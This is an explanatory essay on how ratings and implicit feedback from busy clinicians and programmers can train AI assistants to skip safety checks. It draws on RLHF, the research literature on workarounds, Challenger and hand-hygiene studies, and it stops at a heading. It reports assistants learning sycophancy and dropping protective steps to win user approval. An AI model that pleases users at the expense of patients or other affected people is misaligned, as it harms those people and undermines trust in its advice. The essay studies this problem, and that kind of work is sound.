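# How feedback from busy practitioners can teach AI assistants unsafe shortcuts

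## How an assistant learns from the people who use it

Practitioners who use an AI assistant for skilled work, such as clinicians, pharmacists and programmers, leave a record of their reactions to it. They rate answers, accept or delete suggestions, complain, or move on. The companies that build assistants use these reactions to decide how later versions should behave. This makes assistants more useful, but it is also risky because a practitioner short of time may reward an answer for leaving out a check that takes minutes and prevents a rare harm.

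Suppose a clinician asks an assistant for the dose of a drug that the kidneys clear from the body. The assistant could give the standard dose, or it could first ask for the result of a recent kidney test, which takes the clinician two minutes. Skipping the test harms 1 patient in 500. The drug and the numbers are invented. Asking for the test result is a safety step, which means a check, question, warning or test that is meant to prevent harm and takes the user's time.

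The example is based on real medicine, since many drugs for infections leave the body mainly through the kidneys, and an unadjusted dose can build up when the kidneys work poorly. *Inappropriate Antimicrobial Dosing in Regard to Renal Function in a Tertiary Hospital*, a Greek study, notes that a build-up of β-lactams, the group that includes penicillin, has been linked to seizures. In *Questions to ask when giving medicines advice in renal impairment*, the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service tells British health staff to check kidney function even when they suspect only mild impairment. Prescribers often get this wrong. The review *Widespread inappropriate prescribing for older people with reduced kidney function* collected 30 studies in which the share of older primary care patients with at least one prescription unsuited to their kidneys ranged from 0.6% to 49.1%, with a median of 24.9%. These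 figures don't measure injuries, so they cannot confirm or correct the 1 in 500.

### From example answers to reward signals

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two main steps of post-training at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

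The company first trains the model on a broad set of example answers written by people or existing models. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights so that similar answers become more likely. If many examples show an assistant asking about kidney function before giving a dose, the model will tend to do the same.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and updates the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score, called a reward signal, represents how good a response was. Because people cannot score every response, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer.

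Developers usually combine several reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules for model behavior, and whether users like the response. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns to do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the immediate dose scores 0.8 on user approval and 0.5 on safety, while the request for a kidney test scores 0.6 and 0.9. If both signals count equally, the totals are 1.3 and 1.5, and training favors the request. If user approval counts three times as much as safety, the totals are 2.9 and 2.7, and training favors the immediate dose. This happens whenever approval counts more than twice as much as safety, even if nobody at the company has decided that kidney tests are unimportant.

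According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collecting preference data remains one of the most opaque parts of the process, and as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers gathered them. Outsiders therefore mostly have to infer how much user approval counts in a given commercial assistant.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

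Explicit feedback is a judgment that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a written comment. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1–3% of users are willing to give it, and that those who do often hold extreme opinions. A busy clinician who finds an answer adequate will probably not rate it.

Implicit feedback is user behavior that a developer treats as a judgment, and it is far more plentiful than explicit feedback. Cursor, which makes a code editor, predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The system handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject.

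Developers have to write a rule that turns users' behavior into a number before an assistant can learn from it. RLinf, an open-source reinforcement learning project, published one such rule in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*. Pressing Tab counts as accepting a suggestion, and making any other edit or going ten seconds without pressing Tab counts as rejecting it. A programmer who spends eleven seconds checking whether a suggestion is safe is therefore recorded as rejecting it, while one who accepts it unread supplies a positive example.

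Assistants can also learn from follow-up messages. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a user who demands a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, receives a full sentence, and complains. The method compares how probable each word of the model's answer is with and without the complaint in its input. Training then raises the probability of words that the complaint made more likely and lowers the probability of those it made less likely. A clinician who replies "just give me the dose" would provide the same kind of evidence against asking the question about kidneys.

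Complaints are more common than praise. In a dataset of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations used by Wang and colleagues, about 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labeled the conversations using criteria it had derived from others that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Wang and colleagues then trained models to prefer newly written answers over the ones that had drawn complaints. Training on the full set of complaints raised the score of a model with 14 billion weights from 55.1 to 58.3 on WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. A developer who ignored dissatisfaction would therefore give up real improvements.

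Even the way people read can serve as feedback. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid online workers as they questioned language models. A reward model given only the text predicted the workers' preferences with 55% accuracy, barely above chance. Adding the recordings raised accuracy to 64%, which still left more than a third of the predictions wrong.

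Researchers know that users' behavior is an imperfect guide to their preferences. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates a user's true preference, which nobody observes, from visible actions such as copying, liking or sharing a response. In its model, a user copies a response only if they prefer it and take the trouble to act. A user who doesn't copy a response may therefore dislike it, or may just have no need to copy anything. The method tries to correct for this ambiguity and infer the true preference.

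Even a perfect correction would not solve the kidney problem. These methods try to estimate what the user wants. *UPSHIFT* (2026) states this unusually plainly, defining the target as the user's subjective satisfaction with a response. It assumes that when users step in, they are, on average, trying to get a response that will satisfy them more. That is a reasonable assumption about people at work, but if the clinician is sincerely more satisfied with the immediate dose, an accurate estimate of satisfaction will favor that dose. The calculation does not include the patient's outcome unless another signal adds it.

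### Four routes from a reaction to a changed assistant

User feedback has its most lasting effect when it changes the model's weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model into rewards and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. Other companies are less specific about their methods, but their policies set out which data they may use. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub announced that from April 24 it would train on interactions with its coding assistant, Copilot, from users of its individual plans unless they opted out. The listed data include suggestions that users accepted or modified and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees, and it cites higher acceptance rates as evidence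 of improvement, which means that user reactions serve as both the training data and the measure of success.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have made similar disclosures in summaries that European law requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers interactions from individuals who use ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent, depending on their settings. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, states that chats and coding sessions may be used for training if a user gives feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise allows it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets the company train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out.

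These policies also limit the weights route where many practitioners work. GitHub's change does not apply to Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise, and OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. According to OpenAI's help page for *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, its version for verified American clinicians, it does not train on their content at all. The clinician in the example therefore could not change the model's weights through that product. A programmer with a personal Copilot plan could, and a clinician using an ordinary ChatGPT account might. A clinical product could also inherit habits that its underlying general model learned from millions of other hurried people, although this is an inference.

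A second route is the A/B test, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with those of people who still have the old one. Before a launch, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users. These reactions help decide which model everyone else receives, even if they are never used in training. If testers prefer a version that is quicker because it doesn't ask for kidney tests, that version has an advantage when the company chooses which one to launch.

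People can also respond to feedback by changing the instructions and settings around a model. An operator who hears that the assistant asks too many questions can tell it to ask fewer by adding a line to the system prompt, the text that the operator puts before every conversation. When users dismiss most warnings and carry on, a hospital may raise the alert threshold, the level of estimated risk at which software issues a warning, so that fewer appear. Both changes take effect at once, without retraining the model, and can be sensible if the questions or warnings were useless.

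Stored memory affects one person at a time. The assistant keeps notes about a user and consults them in later conversations. A note such as "wants the dose first, no preliminaries" could lead it to skip the kidney question for one clinician while still asking everyone else. ChatGPT for Clinicians does not train on clinicians' content, but it supports memory, so what a clinician tells it could still change its later answers to that clinician. UPSHIFT similarly adapts a model to one user's past reactions without changing its weights. There is little evidence so far that memory causes harm. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory worsened sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, but it has no evidence of a broad increase.

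### The argument in four premises

The concern about hurried feedback rests on four claims:

1. Hurried practitioners favor answers with fewer safety steps.
2. They seldom see the harm that a skipped step causes.
3. Training makes favored behavior more common.
4. Other reward signals and checks do not fully offset this.

If all four conditions hold, the assistant learns to omit steps it should keep. The process can also reinforce itself through a feedback loop, in which users react to an assistant, their reactions change it, and they then react to the changed version. For example, once an assistant has stopped asking about kidneys, a clinician can no longer reward it for asking.

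Whether clinicians see the harm matters because seeing it would lead them to correct their ratings. In the example, a clinician who skips the test for 100 patients has about an 82% chance of harming none of them (0.998¹⁰⁰). Any harm may appear days after the thumbs-up, when another team is caring for the patient. A long run of uneventful skips can also change what a group considers acceptable, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

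Reinforcement learning is designed to make favored behavior more common, but it is less certain which behavior a model will pick up. Users who reward brisk answers might teach it to drop its pleasantries but keep its questions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes a mild case which shows that it is possible to remove what annoys users without removing what protects people. OpenAI credits user feedback for the update, which cut refusals, caveats and disclaimers. When asked for help with a long-distance archery calculation, the older model began with a long account of what it could not do. The newer one went straight to the physics but still asked for the arrow's mass, the distance and the wind. On an internal test covering medicine, law and finance, the new model also produced 26.8% fewer hallucinations (confident false statements) when it could search the web.

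The fourth premise is likely to be the most disputed. Other signals have failed before, as when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was sycophantic, but they can also succeed. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses and whose judgments become written scoring criteria. Physicians who compared answers found that GPT‑5.5 Instant failed to seek needed context less often than older models or physicians who had unlimited time to write their own answers. Asking for a kidney test is one way to seek that context, so expert review appears to be offsetting users' impatience in health, at least at a company that has paid for it. A field without hundreds of expert reviewers may have nothing comparable.

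No known study covers the whole process, from practitioners' ratings through training to a skipped safety step. Some parts of the process have been measured directly, and others are inferred from research in neighboring fields. The following sections compare the four premises with that evidence.

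## When a workaround is unsafe and when it is sensible

Hurried feedback is harmful only when it teaches an assistant to skip a step that was worth the time. If a clinician dismisses a question about kidney function because the result is already on the screen, an assistant that learns not to ask in such cases has improved. Much of the evidence on telling sensible omissions from unsafe ones comes from hospital wards, where researchers have watched nurses depart from the rules for giving medicines and asked them why.

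### What counts as a workaround

*Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies, only 17 of which defined "workaround". The review defines it as behavior that may differ from the procedure an organization prescribes or intends, and that gets past or temporarily fixes a real or perceived obstacle so that someone can reach a goal or reach it more easily. Both parts of the definition apply when a nurse who should scan the barcode on a patient's wristband scans a copy on a sticker instead.

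Sometimes the obstacle is the safety step itself. The review counts skipping an identity check to save time as a workaround. *Understanding the Social Contagion Effect of Safety Violations within a Construction Crew*, a simulation of building workers, distinguishes barriers put there deliberately as safety controls from barriers such as missing equipment. The nurses' definition covers both, so a workaround may be harmless, beneficial or dangerous. An unsafe shortcut is a workaround that omits a safety step whose expected benefit, counted over everyone affected, outweighs the burden of doing it.

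Several related terms overlap with these. An error is unintended, as when a clinician means to check a patient's kidney function and forgets. A violation is a knowing breach of a rule. Many workarounds are violations, but some nurses in the reviewed studies didn't know the policy they were departing from. Improvisation means inventing a way to proceed when the usual one fails, such as phoning the laboratory because the computer is down, and it may not break any rule. A justified exception is a departure from a rule for a good enough reason in the case at hand, whether or not the rule-writers foresaw it.

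*Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* links violations more to attitudes and social factors, and errors more to limits on how people process information. This difference could matter for training. If ratings follow the same pattern, raters' slips would scatter, while a shared attitude toward a tedious step would push many ratings the same way. A model trained on those ratings would be more likely to learn the attitude than the slips.

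### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers use "work as imagined" for the job as rule-writers picture it and "work as done" for the job as people carry it out. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, compared the two on six wards of two Australian hospitals. They mapped the official steps for giving medicines with each hospital's electronic system, using its policies, its training sessions and the advice of its experts. A researcher then observed all or part of 91 shifts and noted where nurses departed from these steps. The study also included 46 interviews and seven focus groups. Of its 113 participants, 106 were nurses and the rest helped to introduce or support the software.

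In the mapped procedure, a nurse wheels a computer to the bedside, confirms the patient's identity, gives the medicines and signs them off at the time. On the wards, nurses left the computer in the corridor and memorized the order. They lined up cups marked with bed numbers for several patients, or signed for a medicine before giving it. Some of these workarounds saved time, but some protected patients. Nurses left the computer outside the rooms of infectious patients so that it wouldn't carry resistant bacteria to the next bed. They knew this made a medication mix-up more likely, so a colleague might stand at the door and read the record aloud.

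Much of this did not appear in the official record. Some nurses gave medicines early and signed for them at the scheduled time, so the doses appeared to be on time. Staff who supported the software acknowledged that they had to infer what had happened. A developer studying an assistant's logs has a similar problem, because a clinician who skips the assistant's question may have already checked the answer on paper.

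Software can also create the pressure that leads to a workaround. At one hospital, an alert for overdue medicines appeared beside patients' names, where colleagues could work out which nurse was behind. Nurses there described the alert as a sign of personal failure. At the other hospital, the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's record, and nurses generally treated it as a reminder. Nurses at the second hospital also shared patients as a team, so the placement of the alert may not explain the whole difference. The fieldwork appears to be much older than the paper (the ethics approval numbers point to about 2010), so the details of the software may no longer be typical.

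### The case for practitioners' judgment

Practitioners often know things about a safety step that its designers don't, such as when the scanner is broken, when a colleague has already made the check, when two rules conflict and what else needs doing. *Guidelines should consider clinicians' time needed to treat* (Johansson, Guyatt and Montori, 2023) cites a simulation in which an American primary care doctor with 2,500 adult patients would need up to 27 hours per working day to follow and document every applicable guideline. Preventive recommendations from a single national task force would take 7.4 hours. Someone has to decide what to leave out, and the clinician treating the patient usually knows the most about them.

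Nurses in the Australian study made the same argument about double checks. One told the researcher that if two nurses went to the bedside for every intravenous drug, "the patients would die from not getting their medications", but that a second person always came along for the more dangerous drugs. This nurse was judging where a check does the most good, and research partly supports that judgment. Debono and colleagues cite evidence that a bedside double check adds little safety unless the second nurse works independently of the first.

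Some rules are obviously wasteful. *Do healthcare professionals work around safety standards, and should we be worried?* (Clark, Lawton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital that required clinicians to re-enter an order not to resuscitate at every readmission, although the order stayed valid for up to a year. Some patients came back every week. Clinicians entered the order once and did not re-enter it when the patient returned.

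Clark and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on departures from 21 kinds of safety standard. Six papers presented the workarounds as helping patients more often than harming them, four described negative effects on patients, and four were neutral. This is weak support for practitioners because the review included only papers with a "Safety II" perspective, which treats people's ability to adapt as a source of safety, and the papers mostly reported what people believed the effects were. In their 2013 review, Debono and colleagues found no study that had measured a safety benefit from a workaround. They did find a study in which nurses who skipped the identity check were significantly more likely to make an error with an intravenous drug, although this association doesn't prove that the skipped check caused the errors.

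In their ward study, Debono and colleagues cite work suggesting that patients can do better when staff work around operational failures, such as missing supplies, and that outcomes tend to be worse when staff use a workaround to avoid a process. A hurried clinician who rewards an assistant for dropping the kidney question is encouraging the second kind of workaround, unless they have a reason to think the question is redundant.

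### Where experience misleads

For an earlier study, *Nurses' perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice*, Bianchi and Ghirotto (2021) interviewed 16 nurses at one Swiss hospital in late 2019 about times when they had not followed a protocol. Nurses said the time they saved let them do what they saw as their real job, caring for patients. Several treated their experience as permission to decide which steps mattered. One doubted that anything serious would happen if staff didn't disinfect their hands every time they served a meal tray.

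That nurse may have been right, but serving trays is a poor way to find out, because an infection takes time to appear and nobody can easily trace it to one person's hands. Practitioners do the extra work of a step every day but may never see the harm it prevents, so their judgment deserves more trust on how much work the step takes than on how much harm it prevents. Pharmacists in one of the papers that Clark and colleagues reviewed regularly skipped checks for fraud and for cheaper alternatives because prescriptions almost never failed them. Skipping a check is reasonable when it catches small losses, but a check that catches one lethal prescription a year would seem just as pointless to the pharmacists.

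Psychologists have found the same weakness in the laboratory. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, describe a choice between losing 3 for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2. Most people who read the odds accept the certain loss, but most who learn them by trying the options choose the gamble. Across many such experiments, when the rare event had a probability of 5% or less, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 13.3 percentage points, and those who learned from experience acted as if the rare event mattered less. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports the same tendency for events with a probability below 20%.

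A kidney test involves a similar choice between a small, certain inconvenience and a small risk of serious harm. But unlike people playing for small stakes, clinicians have training and guidelines as well as experience, and a patient's injury is harder to forget than a lost bet. One of the Swiss nurses took safety lightly when newly qualified but became more careful after seeing and making mistakes. We can infer the likely direction of the bias from the experiments, but not its size on a ward.

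### A cost-benefit test

Neither the rulebook nor the practitioner is always right, so we have to test the step itself. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) proposes testing computer security advice by comparing the total effort it requires from all users with the losses it prevents. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. That averages six minutes per user per year, or just under a second a day. Advice that takes longer than this to follow wastes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

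For one use of a safety step, the test is

p × H > c

where c is the cost of the step, p is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and H is the size of the harm in the same units as the cost. Dividing both sides by p gives H > c/p. In words, the harm must be worse than the price of averting it.

In the kidney example, c is two minutes. If the test prevents all the harm that skipping it would cause, p is 1/500, and preventing one harm takes 2 × 500 = 1,000 minutes of clinicians' time, or nearly 17 hours. The trial protocol *Health dialogue intervention versus opportunistic screening in primary care* includes this quantity, the clinician time needed to improve one person's outcome, among its measures of "time needed to treat". Johansson and colleagues want guideline committees to consider such demands on clinicians' time before they recommend anything.

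Whether it is worth spending 1,000 minutes to prevent one harm depends on how serious the harm is. A seizure followed by a long hospital stay could easily take up more staff time than that, even before counting what the patient went through, but a day of mild nausea would not. If the test prevents only half of these harms, preventing one takes 2,000 minutes. Recommended work already adds up to 27 hours a day, so the test also has to do more good than whatever it displaces. A thousand minutes is fifty 20-minute appointments, and if those appointments would prevent two equally serious harms, the clinician should keep them and skip the test.

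The hardest number to estimate is p. On a ward where most people follow a rule, the harm rate may be far lower than it would be without the rule, so an effective rule can look useless. Herley's test has the same problem, because it treats present losses as the most that advice could save, even though some users were already following the advice when those losses occurred.

The test counts everyone's losses and gains, but the person who rates an answer may feel only some of them. Suppose the harm is as bad as losing 5,000 minutes of a clinician's time, another invented figure. Each kidney test then prevents an average of 10 minutes' worth of harm and takes 2 minutes, for a net gain of 8. The clinician spends the 2 minutes, but the benefit goes to the patient. A clinician would prefer the immediate dose if they gave the patient's harm less than a fifth of the weight they gave their own time,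 or if they weighted both equally but believed the risk was below 1 in 2,500, and their thumbs-up would look the same either way.

The clinician and the patient can therefore rank the two answers differently and both be rational. The clinician may not be selfish, since the two minutes might go to the next patient. Herley made a similar point about computer users, who had little reason to work to prevent fraud when banks absorbed almost all the losses.

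Whether a shortcut is unsafe depends on what was likely when the practitioner acted, because the word "expected" is in the definition. If the kidney test is worth doing, skipping it is an unsafe shortcut every time, including the 499 times in 500 when nothing happens.

### Hard cases

Skipping a step can be sensible when someone else has already done it. If this morning's kidney result is in the record, a second test today would usually add almost nothing. Skipping is riskier when the clinician only assumes that someone else has checked. Clark and colleagues describe pharmacists who didn't check prescriptions against local guidelines because they thought that was the prescriber's job. If a pharmacist does catch 90% of the dosing harms, the clinician's own test prevents only 1 harm in 5,000 patients, and preventing each one takes 10,000 minutes instead of 1,000. If the pharmacist is relying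 on the clinician in turn, nobody does the check, even though preventing a harm would still take 1,000 minutes.

A step can also be useless for most patients and vital for a few. Suppose that one patient in ten has weak kidneys and a 1 in 50 risk of harm, and that the others have no risk. The average risk is still 1 in 500, but testing only the vulnerable patients would take 100 minutes per harm averted. Clinicians often need the test to find out who is vulnerable, but they can sort patients roughly by age and earlier results. A rule that flagged three patients in ten, including all the vulnerable ones, would take 300 minutes of testing per harm averted. Skipping the test for the other seven would then be a good workaround, though it would still be a bad idea to skip it for everyone if the harm is serious.

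Other steps protect someone outside the exchange. Disinfecting hands between meal trays does little for the patient just served, but it may protect the next one from infection. A software security test mainly protects the program's users, and the programmer who finds the test tedious may never meet them. The definition counts these people, so a step can meet it even when both the practitioner and the person in front of them would rather skip it.

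Some steps exist only for legal cover. *Factors contributing to healthcare professionals' adaptive capacity with hospital standardization* mentions that fear of reprimands or lawsuits led doctors to order X-rays "just to be safe" and nurses to take fall precautions for patients who were not at risk. If a step does nothing except shift blame, leaving it out cannot be an unsafe shortcut. It may still be a bad idea for the practitioner, since nurses in the Australian study expected no support from their hospital if something went wrong after a workaround. Paperwork can also have a second use, as when the next shift learns from a signature made for legal reasons that a patient has already had a dose.

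In an emergency, delay can itself harm the patient. The same review describes nurses who disregarded the protocol for counting surgical instruments when a patient's life was in immediate danger. In the kidney example, suppose that a two-minute wait would cause an equally serious harm in 1 patient in 100. Waiting would then do five times as much harm as the test could prevent, so the clinician should give the drug first. The test should still be done, because the clinician can check the result before the next dose.

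Few people can do these calculations at a bedside. Debono and colleagues suggest that hospitals sort their policies in advance, using a scheme adapted from antibiotic prescribing. Staff could work around a green policy when doing so helps, would need a senior colleague's guidance to work around an orange one, and could never work around a red one.

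## How skipped steps come to seem normal

A hospital can sort its policies by risk, but the people who follow them may gradually come to judge the risk differently. The best-known account of how this happens is Diane Vaughan's normalization of deviance, which she developed to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after years of damage to a part that then failed, killing all seven people on board. If her account also fits clinics and software teams, practitioners who reward an assistant for skipping a check may sincerely believe the check is unnecessary.

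### Vaughan's account of Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. On the second shuttle flight, the gas eroded a ring, and the designers had not expected this. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that they understood it, and judged the joint safe to fly. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes one of their repairs, a heat-resistant putty used as an extra sealant. The shuttle came home safely, but the erosion eventually returned, and the engineers repeated the same steps.

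Reviewers compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted, so a result that might have alarmed them at the start looked only slightly worse than the last one. Each joint had a backup ring. Because the backups kept holding, NASA waived the requirements for the rings instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. Vaughan says in the film that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

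In *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's two shuttle accidents, Vaughan explains why the engineers weren't more alarmed. Some of the evidence was mixed, since after a flight with damage the next would have less or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some was weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. And some damage became so frequent that it seemed to show that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

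Vaughan found that no one had broken the rules and that the launch resulted from conformity to the group's norms, according to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had blamed flawed decisions by managers, and many people concluded that those managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Vaughan disagreed, saying that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", as quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

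No one had hidden the problem. Before every launch, engineers defended their risk assessments in a formal review that was open to all and designed to be adversarial. But the reviewers relied on information from the same project groups that had already accepted the erosion, so the review confirmed the groups' judgment. Following the procedure even made people more confident, because they believed they had done everything possible to keep the crew safe. NASA stopped flights for obviously dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it weighed ambiguous problems, which the shuttle seemed to tolerate, against the launch schedule.

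In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck it during launch. Before the first shuttle flew, designers had accepted that the tiles protecting it from heat would suffer some damage, and had budgeted for replacing them. So when foam damaged tiles on the first flight, NASA treated it as a maintenance matter. Engineers had written worried memos about the O-rings, but Vaughan found no similar memos about the foam.

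Normalization differs from violation in how staff regard the skipped step. A nurse who skips an identity check and feels guilty about it is committing a violation. The practice has been normalized once the ward's staff think skipping the check is the proper way to work and would be puzzled if an outsider objected.

### Drift without a change of belief

A group can also become less safe while its beliefs about danger stay the same. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes all the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organization goes broke past the first, the workload becomes unacceptable past the second, and the work is no longer safe past the third. People constantly vary how they work because local conditions change, and Rasmussen compares these variations to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But workers notice which variations take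 less effort, and managers encourage those that cost less. Both pressures push the work toward the safety boundary.

People get little warning that skipping steps is becoming dangerous, because a hazardous system usually has several layers of defense and nothing visible happens when one person drops a layer. Whether that was safe depends on whether other people have kept their own layers in place, which that person often cannot see. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. He traces the accident to separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo, passenger numbers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. Each decision-maker was trying to be efficient, and none of them could see the whole system.

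In 2006, René Amalberti and colleagues applied the idea of drift to health care. *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?* (English and Vincent, 2026) explains their view that small departures from written procedure occur in every safety-critical system, and that managers as well as staff often see them as efficient. When pressure rises, the departures become more frequent and turn into accepted workarounds, a state Amalberti and colleagues called "borderline tolerated conditions of use". Most departures in this state pass without comment, but several at once can seriously harm a patient. A "forbidden space" lies beyond it, where staff clearly exceed the limits of good practice and put patients in immediate danger.

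English and Vincent illustrate the range with hospital units for sick newborns. Under moderate pressure, staff might check vital signs less often for stable babies who meet agreed criteria. Under much greater pressure, they might give treatments without properly checking the baby's identity. Good practice may return when the pressure eases, unless the pressure has lasted so long that the workarounds have become entrenched. Amalberti and colleagues thought organizations could manage violations but never eliminate them, because people use them to adapt to changing conditions. They recommended relaxing some rules, having colleagues monitor one another, and restraining the few dangerous individuals.

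A single workplace can fit all three accounts, but they suggest different remedies. In a clinic that has stopped testing kidney function before prescribing, Vaughan's account fits best if the staff now think the test is pointless and teach newcomers to skip it. Rasmussen's explains more if they would gladly run the test with ten more minutes per patient. Amalberti's fits if the staff and their manager all know the rule and treat breaking it as necessary to get through the day. Hiring another nurse might restore the test where time is the problem, but it would do little where the staff think the test is pointless. An AI assistant could get a thumbs-up for skipping the kidney question in any of these clinics.

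### Why a clean record misleads

NASA's engineers could examine eroded rings, but a clinician who skips a kidney test usually knows only that nothing seemed to go wrong. At the example's harm rate of 1 in 500, the chance of harming nobody is 82% after 100 skips and still 37% after 500 (0.998⁵⁰⁰), even though 500 skips cause one harm on average. The chance falls to 5% after about 1,500 skips.

These figures assume that the clinician learns of every harm and knows what caused it. If clinicians instead connected only one harm in four with the skipped test, their records would appear free of harm much more often. They might miss the others because those harms appear late, on another ward, or in a patient who was already very ill.

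| Tests skipped | Chance of causing no harm | Chance of noticing no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 95% |
| 500 | 37% | 78% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 47% |

A clean record is only weak evidence of safety. A clinician might think it equally likely that skipping the test harms 1 patient in 500 or only 1 in 5,000. If they skip 100 tests and see no harm, and would have noticed any, their confidence in the lower rate should rise from 50% to just 54%. Even after 500 uneventful skips, it should rise only to 71%. A few months without harm is therefore too little evidence to conclude that the test is useless.

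Groups could do better by combining their records. If 20 clinicians each skip 100 tests, we would expect four harms, with about a 2% chance of none. A ward that counted its injuries and investigated their causes would probably discover the problem. Merely asking staff how things were going would produce mostly reassuring stories, because about 16 of the 20 would have caused no harm.

The same arithmetic applies to the shuttle, which had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger was lost. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been 38%. Vaughan writes that these successes helped persuade NASA that the shuttle was an operational vehicle, although it was still experimental.

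### What workload does to compliance

Hand washing in hospitals is a useful test of how pressure affects safety steps, because it takes the caregiver's time and mostly protects other people. Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, tracked 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals over more than 13.7 million occasions when they should have cleaned their hands. Over a typical 12-hour shift, compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points, and fell further when work was more intense. AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015) gives the average rates as about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last, a relative drop of nearly a fifth.

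Longer breaks between shifts raised compliance again, especially for people who had ended the previous shift badly. This looks more like Rasmussen's pressure than Vaughan's normalization, because a few days off probably wouldn't restore a belief the caregivers had lost. Dai gave a similar explanation in Fierce Healthcare's *Hand-hygiene compliance drops at the end of shifts*, saying that tired people under pressure may focus on their main tasks, such as assessing patients and giving out medicines, and neglect hand washing.

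But fatigue during the shift can't explain why caregivers missed more than half of their opportunities in the first hour. Possible reasons include a relaxed local norm, badly placed sinks, and too few staff, but we can't use the study's estimates of change over a shift to distinguish between them.

Other studies suggest that the effect of workload depends on how heavy it already is. *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* analyzed 42,349 opportunities for hand hygiene and found no significant difference in compliance between low and medium workloads. Compliance fell once caregivers faced about 30 opportunities an hour, or one every two minutes. *High Bed Occupancy Rates in Internal Medicine Departments* covered 12,736 opportunities over 1,043 days in wards that were, on average, 99% full. A 10% rise in occupancy went with a 1.3% decline in compliance, a small effect that was not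 adjusted for other differences between busy and quiet days. Overall compliance was 78%, far higher than in the study by Dai and colleagues, perhaps partly because infection control nurses and other trained observers were watching.

The pattern extends beyond hand washing. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes a survey in which nurses at two well-regarded children's hospitals said they were more likely to violate procedures for giving medicines in emergencies than in routine work. *Hand hygiene improvement of individual healthcare workers*, a study of several intensive care units, found that individuals improved more after a hand-washing campaign where there were more nurses per patient. This association suggests that staffing may affect improvement, but does not prove it.

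Managers can counter drift, though the gains may fade. In later research by Dai's team, hospitals gave caregivers badges that monitored their hand washing. According to UCLA Anderson Review, compliance rose until month 20, then fell back by the end of three years to its level in the first month of monitoring. The researchers calculated that it would take ten years of decline to erase the benefit completely. This pattern fits Rasmussen's earlier argument that safety campaigns work only while they keep up continuous pressure against the demands of the job.

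This research supports the first premise of the argument about hurried feedback only indirectly, because none of the studies measured how caregivers rate advice. The studies show that busy practitioners perform fewer safety steps themselves, which makes it plausible that they would also prefer an assistant that asks for fewer.

### Hindsight and blame

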